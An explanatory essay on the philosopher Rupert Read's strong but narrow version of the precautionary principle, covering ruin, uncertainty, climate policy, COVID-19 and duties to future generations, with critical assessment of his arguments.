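# Rupert Read's philosophy of precaution

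## What is the precautionary principle, and which version does Rupert Read defend?

The precautionary principle is the rule that uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay guarding against it. Governments have written it into environmental agreements since the 1980s, and the European Union counts it among its official environmental principles. Lawyers, scientists and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. On a modest reading, a government may restrict a chemical before anyone has proved it harmful, while on a demanding reading, the manufacturer must show that the chemical is safe before selling it.

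Rupert Read (born 1966) is a British philosopher who defends something close to the demanding reading, but only for a small class of threats. He made his name as a scholar of Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher of language, and co-edited the collection *The New Wittgenstein* in 2000. He taught at the University of East Anglia from 1997, according to his *Academic CV*, and left in 2023. He has been a spokesperson for the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion and now co-directs the Climate Majority Project, which seeks support for climate action among people who would never join such protests.

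### From *Vorsorge* to Wingspread

The principle descends from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. English writers often translate *Vorsorge* as "foresight", but in *The precautionary principle under fire* (2017), Read and the environmental scientist Tim O'Riordan suggest the more literal "fore-care". They date the principle's rise in European policy to the mid-1970s, when pollution was crossing borders and governments could not wait for proof of who had harmed whom. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), the first international text to name the principle was the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

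Most of the disputed wording comes from three later texts. In the Bergen Declaration of 1990, ministers from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe agreed that, where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify delaying measures against environmental degradation. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has almost the same sentence, but it is softer because states apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities" and the measures they may not postpone are "cost-effective" ones. A group of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further in January 1998, at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if cause and effect are not fully established scientifically.

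These wordings illustrate the difference between weak and strong versions of the principle. The Rio sentence rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but a government could accept it and still decline to act because of the expense. The Wingspread sentence calls for government action, and it also drops the word "serious". Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accordingly class Bergen as weak and Wingspread as strong. Between them they place moderate versions, common in law, which treat a possible grave harm as a reason for precaution but not a decisive one. They add that a version's strength depends on who bears the burden of proof, what evidence counts, how grave the harm must be, and how forceful the response must be.

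The sorting is less exact than it looks. The sentence just before the famous one in the Bergen text says that environmental measures "must anticipate, prevent and attack the causes of environmental degradation". That is a definite requirement, and it matters here because Read starts from the Bergen text.

### Risk, uncertainty and ruin

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Read imagines a bag that holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones. At first, there is no particular reason to take an even bet that the next ball will be black. After a red ball is drawn and not replaced, 25 of the remaining 49 balls are black, so the chance of black is about 51 per cent and the bet is worth taking. Risk, in this strict sense, is a possible harm (here a lost stake) whose probability someone can calculate. A person faces uncertainty when they cannot calculate the probability or size of the harm, perhaps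 because nobody knows what the bag held at the start, or because each draw changes the contents. Read thinks that people make almost every decision outside a casino under uncertainty, and that decisions about the climate have both problems.

Ruin is harm from which the affected system cannot recover, such as the extinction of a species. Small chances of ruin add up in a way that small chances of ordinary loss do not. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. At one chance in ten thousand, it reaches 63 per cent after ten thousand exposures and passes 99 per cent after fifty thousand. Each exposure looks reasonable on its own, and the reasoning that permits one also permits the next. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application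 to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that a society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The chance of ruin approaches certainty only if the exposures continue indefinitely and the probability for each does not shrink towards zero. A society that ran such a risk once and then stopped would face only a one in ten thousand chance of ruin.

The paper's lead author, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is a professor of risk engineering at New York University who wrote *The Black Swan*. He, Read and three co-authors reserve the precautionary principle for harm that is irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through a whole connected system such as the biosphere. They apply it only to risks that are both systemic and fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme events are likelier than in a bell curve and can outweigh all the rest. Wealth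 is fat-tailed, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while body weight is thin-tailed. They leave all other risks to ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected gains and losses weighted by their probabilities. They put nuclear power in small quantities in this category because they expect an accident to stay local, but they apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed. They argue that cost-benefit analysis fails where ruin is possible, because they count the loss as infinite, and an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero exceeds every finite gain. Anyone who proposes an action that risks ruin must therefore show with near-certainty that it is safe.

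### The critics' dilemma

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), defends the principle but reports a standard objection that he thinks its defenders have answered badly. Critics say that a weak version is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution (people insure their houses without proof of a coming fire), and that a strong version is incoherent, because precautions carry dangers too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the second criticism in *Precautions & nature*, where he writes that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report the critics' example of a poor country where banning a pesticide may help malaria to spread. A strong principle would require the government to ban the pesticide but, when applied to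 the ban itself, would forbid it.

One proposed repair is to ignore any threat that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel replies that the harms of the precaution may also meet that standard, and then the contradiction returns. He prefers to define proportionality precisely. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it, and among consistent precautions, cheaper ones are better. He also uses the weak version to rule out ways of deciding that stall whenever the science is unsettled.

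Read would add that many people reject this supposedly trivial point in practice. In The Philosophers' Magazine he complains that the "merchants of doubt", a phrase he borrows for those who stir up doubt about climate change, have persuaded much of the public that lack of certainty is a reason to do nothing. The point is therefore worth stating even if it is a truism, but it doesn't settle what to do next, and Read wants a principle that does.

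### Strong in its demand, narrow in its scope

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* (2017), Read quotes the Bergen text as perhaps the most widely accepted version for public policy. The version he builds on it is much stricter. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the dangerous action, so those who object need not prove harm. *Are some risks just too big to take?*, a University of East Anglia explainer of his position, gives the strongest form of this demand: advocates of the action must show that the risk of ruin is zero, provided that some other course avoids it.

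That proviso is part of a rule about when the principle applies, which Read sets out in The Philosophers' Magazine. He warns against applying the principle too easily when nothing ruinous is at stake, or when every available option risks ruin, as in a triage ward where the doctors cannot save everyone. When an action might bring ruin and a viable alternative would not, Read says the principle should veto the action, above all when nobody can calculate the odds.

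"Strong but narrow" is an interpretation, not Read's own label. Taleb and colleagues use the phrase "the strong version of the PP" in the 2014 paper when they argue that a product recall would come too late for a systemic danger, but they do not define it there. They prefer to contrast a "naive" principle, which would justify any act of caution, with their own "non-naive" one. In the 2017 chapter and the magazine essay, Read does not sort versions into weak and strong.

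The scope rule gives Read a fair answer to the dilemma. A principle that applies only when one option is free of ruin cannot forbid that option on grounds of ruin, so it passes Steel's test of consistency. The remaining danger is that the principle is empty. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had earlier limited precaution to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to work and costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that this makes the choice too easy, since almost any decision rule would recommend the precaution. Read does not limit himself to cheap precautions. In the 2017 chapter he expects "painful changes" and treats lost economic growth as trivial beside a possible end to civilisation. Many economists would reject that trade, so his principle is not empty. But someone must still judge whether the alternative is free of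 ruin, and in a hard case most of the argument will depend on that judgement.

All this depends on keeping the threshold at ruin, but Read does not keep it there. Even within the 2014 paper, the threshold changes between the abstract and the introduction. It is lower still in Read and O'Riordan's *APPG Briefing Precautionary Principle* (2017) and Read's *How to save the Precautionary Principle* (2018), both written for British parliamentarians while the United Kingdom was preparing to leave the European Union.

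| Text | Harm that triggers precaution | What the proposer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues, abstract | "severe harm to the public domain" | Near-certainty of safety |
| Taleb and colleagues, introduction | Systemic harm that can involve "total irreversible ruin" | Near-certainty of safety |
| University of East Anglia | "widespread harm" | No risk of ruin, if a safe alternative exists |
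| *APPG Briefing Precautionary Principle* | Serious or irreversible harm | Evidence that no such harm will follow |
| Read, for the House of Lords | "reasonable grounds for concern that an activity could cause harm" | Not stated |

The lower the threshold of harm, the more often a precaution will itself meet it. Rival policies very often both threaten serious harm, as the pesticide and the ban on it do, though they seldom both threaten to end civilisation. If the threshold is only serious harm, the scope rule therefore no longer answers Sunstein's objection. Read and O'Riordan note a smaller problem in their 2017 article, which is that the wording "serious or irreversible" seems to cover harms that are permanent but trivial. They suggest "serious, especially if irreversible" instead, then half withdraw the suggestion because, they say, perhaps no truly irreversible change is trivial.

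The *APPG Briefing Precautionary Principle*, written for Parliament, accepts that precaution must be proportionate, "as otherwise it is unworkable". It explains proportionality as a judgement about benefits and costs and who bears them, including future generations. That is sensible for serious harm, but it differs from the rule in the 2014 paper, which treats ruin as something to "avoid at all costs".

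On a charitable reading, the two can be reconciled. Taleb and colleagues accept that precaution has a place outside ruin problems, and mention that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive. In such cases, they say, precaution is one consideration to balance against others, and it is decisive only in ruin problems. Read's parliamentary pieces would then be about the balancing kind, which is roughly what European law already contained. But he reverses the burden of proof in both settings, so a regulator cannot tell from that demand alone whether costs still count.

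### False alarms and missed disasters

The argument for shifting the burden of proof does not strictly depend on a risk of ruin. Read and O'Riordan start from the care scientists take to avoid false positives, or false alarms, where they announce an effect that turns out not to exist. This care keeps rash claims out of the record, but waiting for stronger evidence before raising an alarm also means missing more real dangers, which are false negatives. A false negative in a laboratory may only delay a discovery, but in public policy it can mean a disaster that nobody warned of. Read and O'Riordan think a scientist's reputation for caution matters little compared with sharing the blame for such a disaster. On their account, precaution means risking false alarms in order to avoid missed disasters.

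They compare the question with aviation, where nobody would board an aircraft that only 99 per cent of experts thought safe. The comparison is loose, because the share of experts who believe something is not the probability that it is true, but it shows that the evidence people ask for depends on what happens if they are wrong.

Suppose, for example, that missing a disaster would be 999 times as bad as heeding a false alarm, and that the precaution works. Heeding the warning then leads to less expected harm whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds one in a thousand. Read would distrust these numbers, because he thinks nobody has them in the cases that matter most. But there is still reason to heed the warning without them, as long as missing the disaster would plainly be far worse than heeding a false alarm.

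Read and O'Riordan's best historical case is leaded petrol. In the early 1980s British campaigners, and then the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, pressed for its removal against the prevailing view of eminent health scientists, whom critics had come to see as too close to the car and oil industries. Read and O'Riordan treat the outcome as a success for precaution. But a case chosen because the warning proved right doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong, and false alarms can do far more harm than damaging a scientist's reputation. Read and O'Riordan also want a ban on neonicotinoids, a group of pesticides that may harm bees, although the studies they cite conflict. If losing the bees would be ruin, the scope rule covers the case. If the loss would be serious but recoverable, the 2014 paper's standard calls for ordinary risk analysis, which means weighing it against the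 harvests that farmers would lose.

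## Why does Read think that knowing less is a reason to do more?

Read thinks that when a danger could be ruinous, doubt about it is a reason to do more to avoid it, whereas people who doubt a danger usually want more research before they act. He argues this most fully in his 2017 chapter on the climate crisis in the collection *Wittgenstein and Scientism*. Scientism is the belief that scientific method is the only sound guide to every question, and Read thinks it lies behind the demand for "evidence-based" policy. He accepts the use of evidence, but argues that a policy based only on the record ignores the rare events that do most of the damage, because they seldom appear in it.

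### From unreliable models to urgent cuts

The chapter begins with the limits of calculation. People can make an economic forecast come true or fail by acting on it, and nobody can predict an invention in detail without inventing it. Read thinks the same limits apply to the climate, because its future depends partly on what people do. Even at a given level of greenhouse gases, the climate will depend on whether people cut down the Amazon rainforest, restore it, or try to cool the planet by engineering. He concludes that these outcomes don't have objective probabilities, as the outcomes of casino games do.

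Cost-benefit analysis needs both those probabilities and a price for each loss. Read thinks it absurd, even obscene, to put a price on the end of civilisation. Bayesians would reply that a probability is only a degree of belief, which a person can have about anything. Read answers in an endnote that such numbers do not measure how large a danger really is, and that a precautionary rule should work without them. This does not fully answer the Bayesians, who claim only to keep choices consistent with one another, not to measure the danger. Anyone who acts under uncertainty is also in effect betting at some odds, even if they never state them.

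Climate sceptics say that climate models are unreliable, so warming may do less harm than scientists expect. Read replies that if the models are unreliable, warming may also do more harm. Underestimating the harm would be the more serious error, because the damage from severe warming has no known upper limit, whereas if warming turns out mild, people will only have paid for emissions cuts they did not need. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* contrasts this with crossing a road, where the worst outcome is being hit by a car, which would be terrible, but everyone knows roughly how bad it could get.

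On Read's account, a sceptic who persuades people that the models are poor strengthens the case for cutting emissions. He allows an exception for someone who thinks the models are complete rubbish and rejects the greenhouse effect itself, because that person has no reason to expect danger. But few sceptics go that far, and those who do cannot explain why the Earth's surface is warmer than the Moon's.

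Read compares the climate to a volcano that people are destabilising by discharging a pollutant. He says they should stop even if nobody knows how likely an eruption is or how bad it would be. He values models for showing that the possible harm is large, but he doesn't think the decision has to wait for detailed ones.

The chapter makes the modest claim that unreliable models are no reason to feel reassured. It also makes the bold claim that a threat nobody can calculate calls for more urgent action than a calculable one.

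### Testing the argument with numbers

An illustration, which is not Read's, shows when the bold claim is true. In it, damage equals the square of warming in degrees Celsius, and ruin starts at 4°C. The probabilities are invented, but Read accepts probabilities used only to express the logic of a situation.

| Expected warming | Average warming | Average damage | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
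| 3°C for certain | 3°C | 9 | None |
| 1°C or 5°C, equally likely | 3°C | 13 | One half |
| 5°C for certain | 5°C | 25 | Certain |
| 3°C or 7°C, equally likely | 5°C | 29 | One half |

The average warming is the same in the first two rows, but uncertainty raises the average damage from 9 to 13 and the chance of ruin from zero to one half. The average damage rises because each extra degree does more damage than the last. Warming of two degrees more than 3°C adds 16 units of damage, while two degrees less avoids only 8. When damage is the square of warming, the average damage equals the square of the average warming plus the variance, a measure of spread, which is 4 here.

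If damage equalled warming, the effect would vanish, because the average would be 3 units in both rows. Read's argument therefore works only if damage accelerates as warming increases or there is a threshold of ruin. Scientists have good reason to expect both from the climate, but that expectation doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

The third row is a harder problem for Read. A certain 5°C is worse than not knowing whether warming will be 1°C or 5°C, so an incalculable threat is not always more urgent than a known one. Ignorance makes things worse only if the central estimate stays the same. Once that estimate is past the point of ruin, uncertainty can reduce the chance of ruin, as the last row shows. A sceptic who thinks the models exaggerate will also lower the central estimate. For example, an even chance of no warming or 4°C gives average damage of 8, slightly less than the damage from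 a certain 3°C, though the chance of ruin is still one half.

Whether a worse prospect strengthens the case for cutting emissions also depends on how much the cuts achieve. If a policy removed one degree of warming, it would save 5 units whether warming was certain to be 3°C or equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C. If it removed a third of the warming, it would save 5 units in the certain case but about 7.2 in the uncertain one, and would bring 5°C down to 3.3°C, below the point of ruin. Cutting emissions is closer to removing a share of the warming, because much of the uncertainty is about how strongly the climate responds to each tonne of carbon dioxide. Read's conclusion therefore holds in this case, although he does not give this reason for it.

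The costs of precaution may be uncertain too. Read considers economic forecasts especially unreliable, so estimates of what rapid emissions cuts would cost can also be too high or too low. He lists "uncontrolled world economic collapse" among the outcomes that a precautionary policy must avoid. His argument therefore needs some reason to think that the worst result of cutting emissions is less bad than the worst result of warming. There is a reasonable case for this, since a government can relax a harmful policy, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Read concedes in an endnote that people may need to know which harms are worse, which still requires comparing them, though not a full cost-benefit analysis.

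### Aircraft safety and expert opinion

Read and O'Riordan compare climate risk with aircraft safety. They cite the American aviation regulator's standard of more than 99.99 per cent operational safety, and say that if only 20 per cent of experts agreed that human-caused climate change was real, that would already be more than enough to "worry deeply".

The regulator's figure describes how reliably aircraft operate, while the 20 per cent is a share of experts, and such a share can badly misstate a danger. Suppose that each of a hundred experts put the chance of a disaster at one in ten. None of them would say they expected it, so the share expecting disaster would be zero, but the danger would be well worth guarding against. And if 99 experts called a plane safe because they had all read the same flawed test report, their agreement would be no better evidence than the report itself. Read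 has a further reason not to treat the 20 per cent as a probability, since he denies that such threats have one.

The comparison does support the weaker claim that if a fifth of the people who study a subject believe in a danger, they probably have some grounds, and everyone else should take the warning seriously. But it doesn't settle how much people should give up in response. A passenger who distrusts a plane can usually take a later one, while replacing fossil fuels requires a much greater sacrifice than waiting for another flight.

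### Does precaution paralyse?

Read applies the precautionary principle only when a viable option avoids ruin, which answers part of Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every course of action. In the 2017 chapter, Read also responds to the suggestion that a truly cautious person would never leave home, for fear of traffic. Staying indoors is dangerous too, he argues, if only for lack of exercise, so people must ask what is precautionary on balance.

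This sounds like the weighing of risks that precaution was supposed to replace. Read admits that actuarial tables can help with a question like crossing the road, but he thinks people base most decisions on rules of thumb, their values and what Wittgenstein called "imponderable evidence". That may be true, but it doesn't answer Sunstein, who could just as well weigh risks by judgement. Once precaution is a matter of balance, the dangers of the precaution count too, and Read's principle differs from ordinary prudence mainly in the weight it gives to harms without a known limit. The two men may be closer than they sound, since Read praises Sunstein in an endnote for allowing some space for an "anti-catastrophe principle", which Read thinks is not far from his own.

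Read's other reply is to look for a third option. When told that the world must choose between genetically modified crops and heavy pesticide use, he rejects both and proposes organic and other ecological farming. This is good advice, since people who present a choice between two policies often leave out others they dislike. But a third option has its own unknowns. Nobody has fed eight billion people by the methods Read prefers, and if those methods failed everywhere at once, they would cause famine. Read and O'Riordan would answer that precaution applies chiefly to new things, and that people already know that things in long use are safe. That is a fair defence of using an old farming method on one farm, but a rapid worldwide switch to that method would itself be new.

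### Telling credible threats from mad ones

Read responds to an objection he finds in an essay by the political theorist David Runciman. If ignorance strengthens the case for action, the wildest threats might seem to deserve the most attention, because people know least about them. Read answers with *On Certainty*, a book of notes from the last years of Wittgenstein's life. In it, Wittgenstein considers statements such as "I have two hands", which nobody can prove or disprove scientifically, because any test would take other certainties of the same kind for granted. He concludes in section 115 that "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty", and in section 450 that a doubt about everything would not be a doubt.

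Read thinks that fears, like doubts, need grounds, and that a threat without grounds doesn't deserve precaution. His example of such a threat is a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth for some unknown slight. He thinks that trying to guard against every conceivable danger of this sort makes no clear sense, so it wouldn't count as extreme care. He accepts that no formula separates mad threats from credible ones, but he thinks the distinction is too basic to need one and that telling them apart takes judgement.

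This answers the pumpkin example, but Wittgenstein's remarks concern someone who doubts everything at once. A person who fears one strange catastrophe may share all the ordinary certainties and have some evidence for that fear.

The absurd-threat objection is also largely Read's own reading of Runciman's essay. *The Precautionary Principle* (Runciman, 2004) discusses a threat that many sensible people believed in, Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The British prime minister Tony Blair was defending the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had found the weapons he had warned of. He said that he might have been wrong about them, but that wrongly trusting Saddam Hussein would have been worse than wrongly attacking him. Read's argument about the climate has the same form. Runciman concludes that such reasoning can justify anything, and that leaders facing a wholly unknowable threat should compare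 the outcomes they can predict and ignore the others.

Read has a better answer to this than the one from *On Certainty*. He thinks precaution should mostly mean that we stop interfering with systems that work, and an invasion is a large interference with unpredictable results. Runciman's own rule is also seriously flawed because it would leave out the disasters that nobody can predict. But Read's preference for not interfering does not show whether a threat is credible.

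Reasonable people disagree about which actions are dangerous enough to call for precaution. Read and many plant scientists disagree about genetically modified crops, and he worries less about an AI takeover than the philosopher Nick Bostrom does. The principle can still work without a formula for deciding such cases. Juries decide what counts as reasonable doubt without one, and people can improve their judgement by giving reasons and comparing past cases. But juries also have a procedure for handling disagreement. Read only touches on one, in an endnote where he says that citizens and not just elites should debate the principle. A public debate and a vote can settle what a country does, but not which side is right about the danger. Putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous action doesn't help either, because someone must first decide that the action is dangerous enough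 for the burden to apply.

### COVID-19 in March 2020

In *What would a precautionary approach to the coronavirus look like?*, Read applied this reasoning to COVID-19 while the facts were still coming in. The essay dates from early March 2020, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. Read argued that governments were under-reacting. There had been no comparable pandemic since the Spanish flu a century earlier, and mass air travel had since made the past a poor guide. People also seemed able to spread the virus for perhaps 14 days or more before they had symptoms, so isolating known cases would always come too late.

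He therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted travel to continue. He called for an end to most flights and cruises, and for areas with few infections to protect themselves from areas with many. Because the old were most at risk, he wanted to close golf clubs, bingo halls and the House of Lords before schools. He wrote that the worst over-reaction could do was cause "a recession or something similar".

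Although Read argued that the danger was incalculable, his essay contains a lot of calculation. He quoted a British government estimate of up to 500,000 deaths, based on 80 per cent of people catching the virus and 1 per cent of those dying. He then raised the death rate to 4 per cent, which gave 2 million deaths, though he called that very unlikely. At about the same time, an article in the London Review of Books gave an expected death rate of just under 1 per cent among known cases if governments acted fast and provided good care. Even the government's figure was a strong reason to act, but Read's argument from ignorance added a reason to act before anyone knew which figure was right.

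Read expected tens of millions of deaths from Covid-19 worldwide, and thought hundreds of millions conceivable. He also wrote that with luck there might be fewer than 10 million, even without strong measures. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. But governments restricted travel and gatherings, and vaccines arrived within a year, so this number doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Read had noted in his 2017 chapter that when a precaution works, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. For the same reason, a mistaken warning is hard to refute once people have acted on it.

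In *How we failed to imagine coronavirus*, written in February 2021, Read contrasts Britain, which by then had one of the world's highest death rates, with Taiwan, where he counts seven deaths. He also praises New Zealand, which locked down early and quarantined arrivals. Being islands helped both countries, but Britain is an island too. Read credits Taleb, Joe Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam with seeing the danger in January 2020. Their note, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, called for limits on movement early in an outbreak, especially when little is known. An international expert panel came to a similar view in 2021. According to Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh's *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, the panel wanted to reverse the alert system's "bias" towards inaction, so that authorities would take precautions unless evidence showed them to be unnecessary.

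Read's claim about costs has held up less well. In a second essay from March 2020, *How to do the right thing in a pandemic*, he weighed lost wealth against lost lives. But lockdowns also interrupted schooling and medical care, and left many people isolated for much longer than the "lonely few months" he expected. *Editor's Notes*, from Collateral Global, a group critical of lockdowns, argues that governments should have been as cautious about these harms as about the virus. This objection is stronger against months of national lockdown than against an early halt to flights, the measure Read pressed for most strongly.

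## What ethical ideas support precaution in Read's climate books?

Ignorance of the odds is only one of Read's reasons for precaution. In the 2017 chapter on the climate crisis, he adds that people may not gamble with some harms even when they can calculate the odds, because it is "just not OK to put others or all of us at risk". This objection would still apply if scientists worked out the probabilities, although the argument from ignorance would lose its force.

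The ban makes precaution a moral rule as well as a prudent one. Betting your own house may be foolish, but secretly betting a neighbour's house wrongs the neighbour, even if the odds are good and the bet wins. In *Parents for a Future* (2021), a short book for general readers, Read makes the similar point that anyone who insists on crossing a road blindfolded should at least not drag their children along. In *Why Climate Breakdown Matters* (2022), he supposes that a reader puts the chance of climate-driven collapse this century at only 5 per cent. He says that ignoring even that chance is playing Russian roulette with the people one loves. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of a shot is higher, at about 17 per cent, but nobody would point a gun at a child even if the chance were only 5 per cent.

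Read limits the ban to "serious enough" harms without saying where these begin. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small, roughly known chance of death, and few people think driving is wrong for that reason. Read's discussion of nuclear waste suggests a way to tell acceptable risks from those the ban should cover. Pedestrians also use cars and can vote for speed limits, whereas people living thousands of years from now will get no electricity from today's reactors, "only poison", and have no say. Read compares leaving them the waste to firing an arrow towards a distant crowd, where not knowing whom it will hit is no defence. The ban is most convincing when, as here, the benefit goes to people other than those at risk.

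### Courage and responsibility

Read and O'Riordan connect precaution with older ideas about responsibility. They cite Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology gives people power over the distant future, and therefore a duty to protect it. They describe precaution as a way of putting this "future-care" into practice. They say that in its early years the principle supported the interests of future generations, especially the poor among them, and of ecosystems, both of which go unseen and unheard.

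Read and O'Riordan also answer the charge that precaution is timid. Aristotle placed courage between two failings, fearfulness and rashness. Read and O'Riordan define recklessness as the absence of precaution, so on their view it takes courage to defend foresight. But whether banning a product is brave or fearful depends on how dangerous the product is, which cannot be determined from Aristotle's account of courage.

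In *Parents for a Future*, Read proposes a permanent panel, the Guardians for Future Generations, to represent future people. Its members would be chosen by lot, like a jury, and could veto laws that harmed the basic interests of people not yet born. He prefers a veto to a share of the votes because future people, if they could vote, would vastly outnumber the living. The guardians would still be living people with interests of their own. Read suggests that people prepare for the role through an exercise in which they speak as their own great-great-grandchildren. This may make them more sympathetic, but they cannot learn from it what those descendants will want beyond basics such as food, water and a habitable climate.

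### From one's own children to the living Earth

The central argument of the book is for parents who care only about their own family. Read thinks that facts about the climate have failed to move people, and that love for their children might succeed. In outline, the argument is:

1. You love your children for their own sake.
2. Loving people for their own sake means caring about what they value most deeply, though not about their every wish.
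3. Your children will value their own children most deeply.
4. You must therefore care about your grandchildren, and the same reasoning extends your care to every later generation.
5. Nobody knows where your descendants will live, and in time they will mix with the rest of humanity, so you can protect them only by protecting people everywhere.
6. All these people will depend on a living Earth, and nobody knows which species or ecosystems they could do without.
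7. Love for your own children therefore commits you to protecting the living Earth far into the future.

Read compares the step between generations to mathematical induction, in which a claim that is true of the first number and carries over from each number to the next is true of them all. He uses precaution to support his claims about where descendants will live and which species they will need. He does not prove these claims, but argues that it would be reckless to assume the opposite.

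Arithmetic supports the claim that descendants will mix with everyone else. In a stable population people have two children each on average, so a person's descendants double every generation until family lines begin to merge. After 33 doublings, or roughly a thousand years, they would outnumber the eight billion people now alive, so many lines must merge before then. Read accepts that some lines die out.

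### Does care fade with distance?

Most people love their children more than they would love a distant descendant. Read thinks such parents have not looked far enough ahead. He imagines their children protesting that a parent who loved them would look after the grandchildren "just as passionately too". The protest is fair against a parent who ignores the grandchildren, but less convincing against one who loves them only slightly less than the children.

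Small losses of care add up over many generations. If care fell by a tenth with each generation, about 35 per cent would remain after ten generations and half of one per cent after fifty. This hardly affects the case for cutting emissions, since Read expects conditions to become almost unbearable within a couple of generations. It matters much more for nuclear waste, which may stay safely in storage for centuries and then leak. A partial reply, which Read does not give, is that as long as the number of descendants doubles with each generation, care for each person could halve and the total would stay the same.

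Read also considers the objection that a niece can love her eccentric aunt without caring about the aunt's hobbies. He replies that raising children is the central project of most people's lives, and that parents who make this impossible for their children harm them. In *Why Climate Breakdown Matters*, he adds that even someone who cannot love people who do not exist yet must protect their children's chance to look after children of their own.

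This is the better version of the argument because it doesn't require us to love everyone in the far future equally. It also avoids a well-known puzzle about future people. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Someone born under a bad climate policy might never have existed under a good one, so it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. In Read's argument, the victims include children who are already alive, because a ruined climate would frustrate their hopes for their own families.

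### People without children, and other people's children

Read has no children. He estimates that the argument applies directly to 80 or 90 per cent of people, and extends it to those who love a niece, a nephew or a friend's child. In the 2022 book, he widens it to include anyone who loves somebody who loves a member of the next generation. That leaves out very few people, and he thinks nobody needs to have an answer for the thoroughly selfish. But the ban on gambling with others should bind selfish people too, so parental love cannot be its only basis. Most people would have a duty to obey the ban even without the motive that love gives them.

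The argument gives less reason to help strangers alive today. Read says that it commits rich countries to helping poor ones, because one's descendants may live anywhere. But a British parent's descendants might not reach Bangladesh for centuries, and they would need the land to be habitable when they arrived. That gives the parent little reason to help the people who live there now through the next flood. Read expects most of his readers to care about strangers already, but then their reason to help is ordinary concern for others rather than concern for their descendants.

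Parents might also prefer to leave their children money, or a refuge in New Zealand. Read thinks that such a refuge would protect them for "a decade or three", and that only collective action can protect anyone for longer. But even if he is right, one more parent joining a campaign barely changes the odds that their child will be protected, while savings help the child fairly reliably. Read could answer that everyone should do their fair share, or that a tiny change in the odds is worth a lot when it affects billions of people. Both are good answers, but they appeal to fairness or to the good of humanity, not just to love for one's own family.

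### Nature for its own sake

In chapter 3 of *Parents for a Future*, Read starts from the view that only humans matter and argues that, in practice, it leads to putting the whole planetary ecosystem first. Estimates of the number of species range from about two million to ten million, and biologists usually cannot prove that people need any particular one. Read treats this ignorance as the best reason to preserve them all, because an ecosystem might depend on an obscure species.

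So far, nature matters in this account only because it supports humans. Read then adds the biologist E. O. Wilson's idea of biophilia, a natural human attraction to living things. If people need wild nature in order to flourish, concern for humans includes more than food and clean air, but it still starts from human needs. Read does not say plainly until the 2022 book that people must ultimately include other animals "for their own sake".

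Someone who values every species for itself can disagree with someone who values nature only for human purposes. For example, health workers have nearly eradicated the Guinea worm, a parasite that causes painful sores. The first person has a reason to object, while the second has almost none. Read's argument for caution is strong at present, but it weakens as biologists learn which species people can do without, and it does not show that nature has value of its own.

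### Care before justice

Read suggests that the first virtue of politics and society is perhaps "taking care of our young", whereas the philosopher John Rawls opened *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by calling justice the first virtue of social institutions. Rawls thought of justice as fair terms between people who cooperate, but future people cannot cooperate with the living, repay them or punish them. In *Parents for a Future*, Read argues that this powerlessness should strengthen our care for them, much as a baby's helplessness does.

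Rawls ran into the same difficulty. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. To make sure they would save for later generations, he assumed they cared about their descendants. He also made them cautious, so that without knowing the odds of ending up in any given position, they choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible. They also do not know which generation they belong to, so the same caution should arguably lead them to secure their society's survival before deciding how to divide its wealth, though Rawls gave far more attention to the division.

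Care cannot fully replace justice, because people care unequally and some hardly care at all. Read draws on both, describing the exclusion of future people from democracy as a lack of justice and hoping that care will move people to correct it.

Read also values traditions that taught people to look ahead. He praises the Iroquois Confederacy for considering the next seven generations in its major decisions, and medieval builders for starting cathedrals they would not live to see finished. In the 2017 chapter, he approves of a peasant or indigenous "safety-first" conservatism and mentions the veneration of Pachamama, the Andean earth goddess. On this view, a religious custom can work as a rule for managing risk even if nobody who follows it could explain the risk. A custom that has lasted for centuries has at least not destroyed the people who kept it. But long survival is poor evidence about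 new dangers, and harmful customs can also last for centuries.

### Climate breakdown as a white swan

Taleb calls a rare, unforeseen event with major effects a black swan. Read calls climate breakdown a white swan, because anyone with a basic understanding of the science should expect it if emissions continue. This seems to conflict with his argument from uncertainty, since people who can see a disaster coming hardly need a principle for dealing with the unknown.

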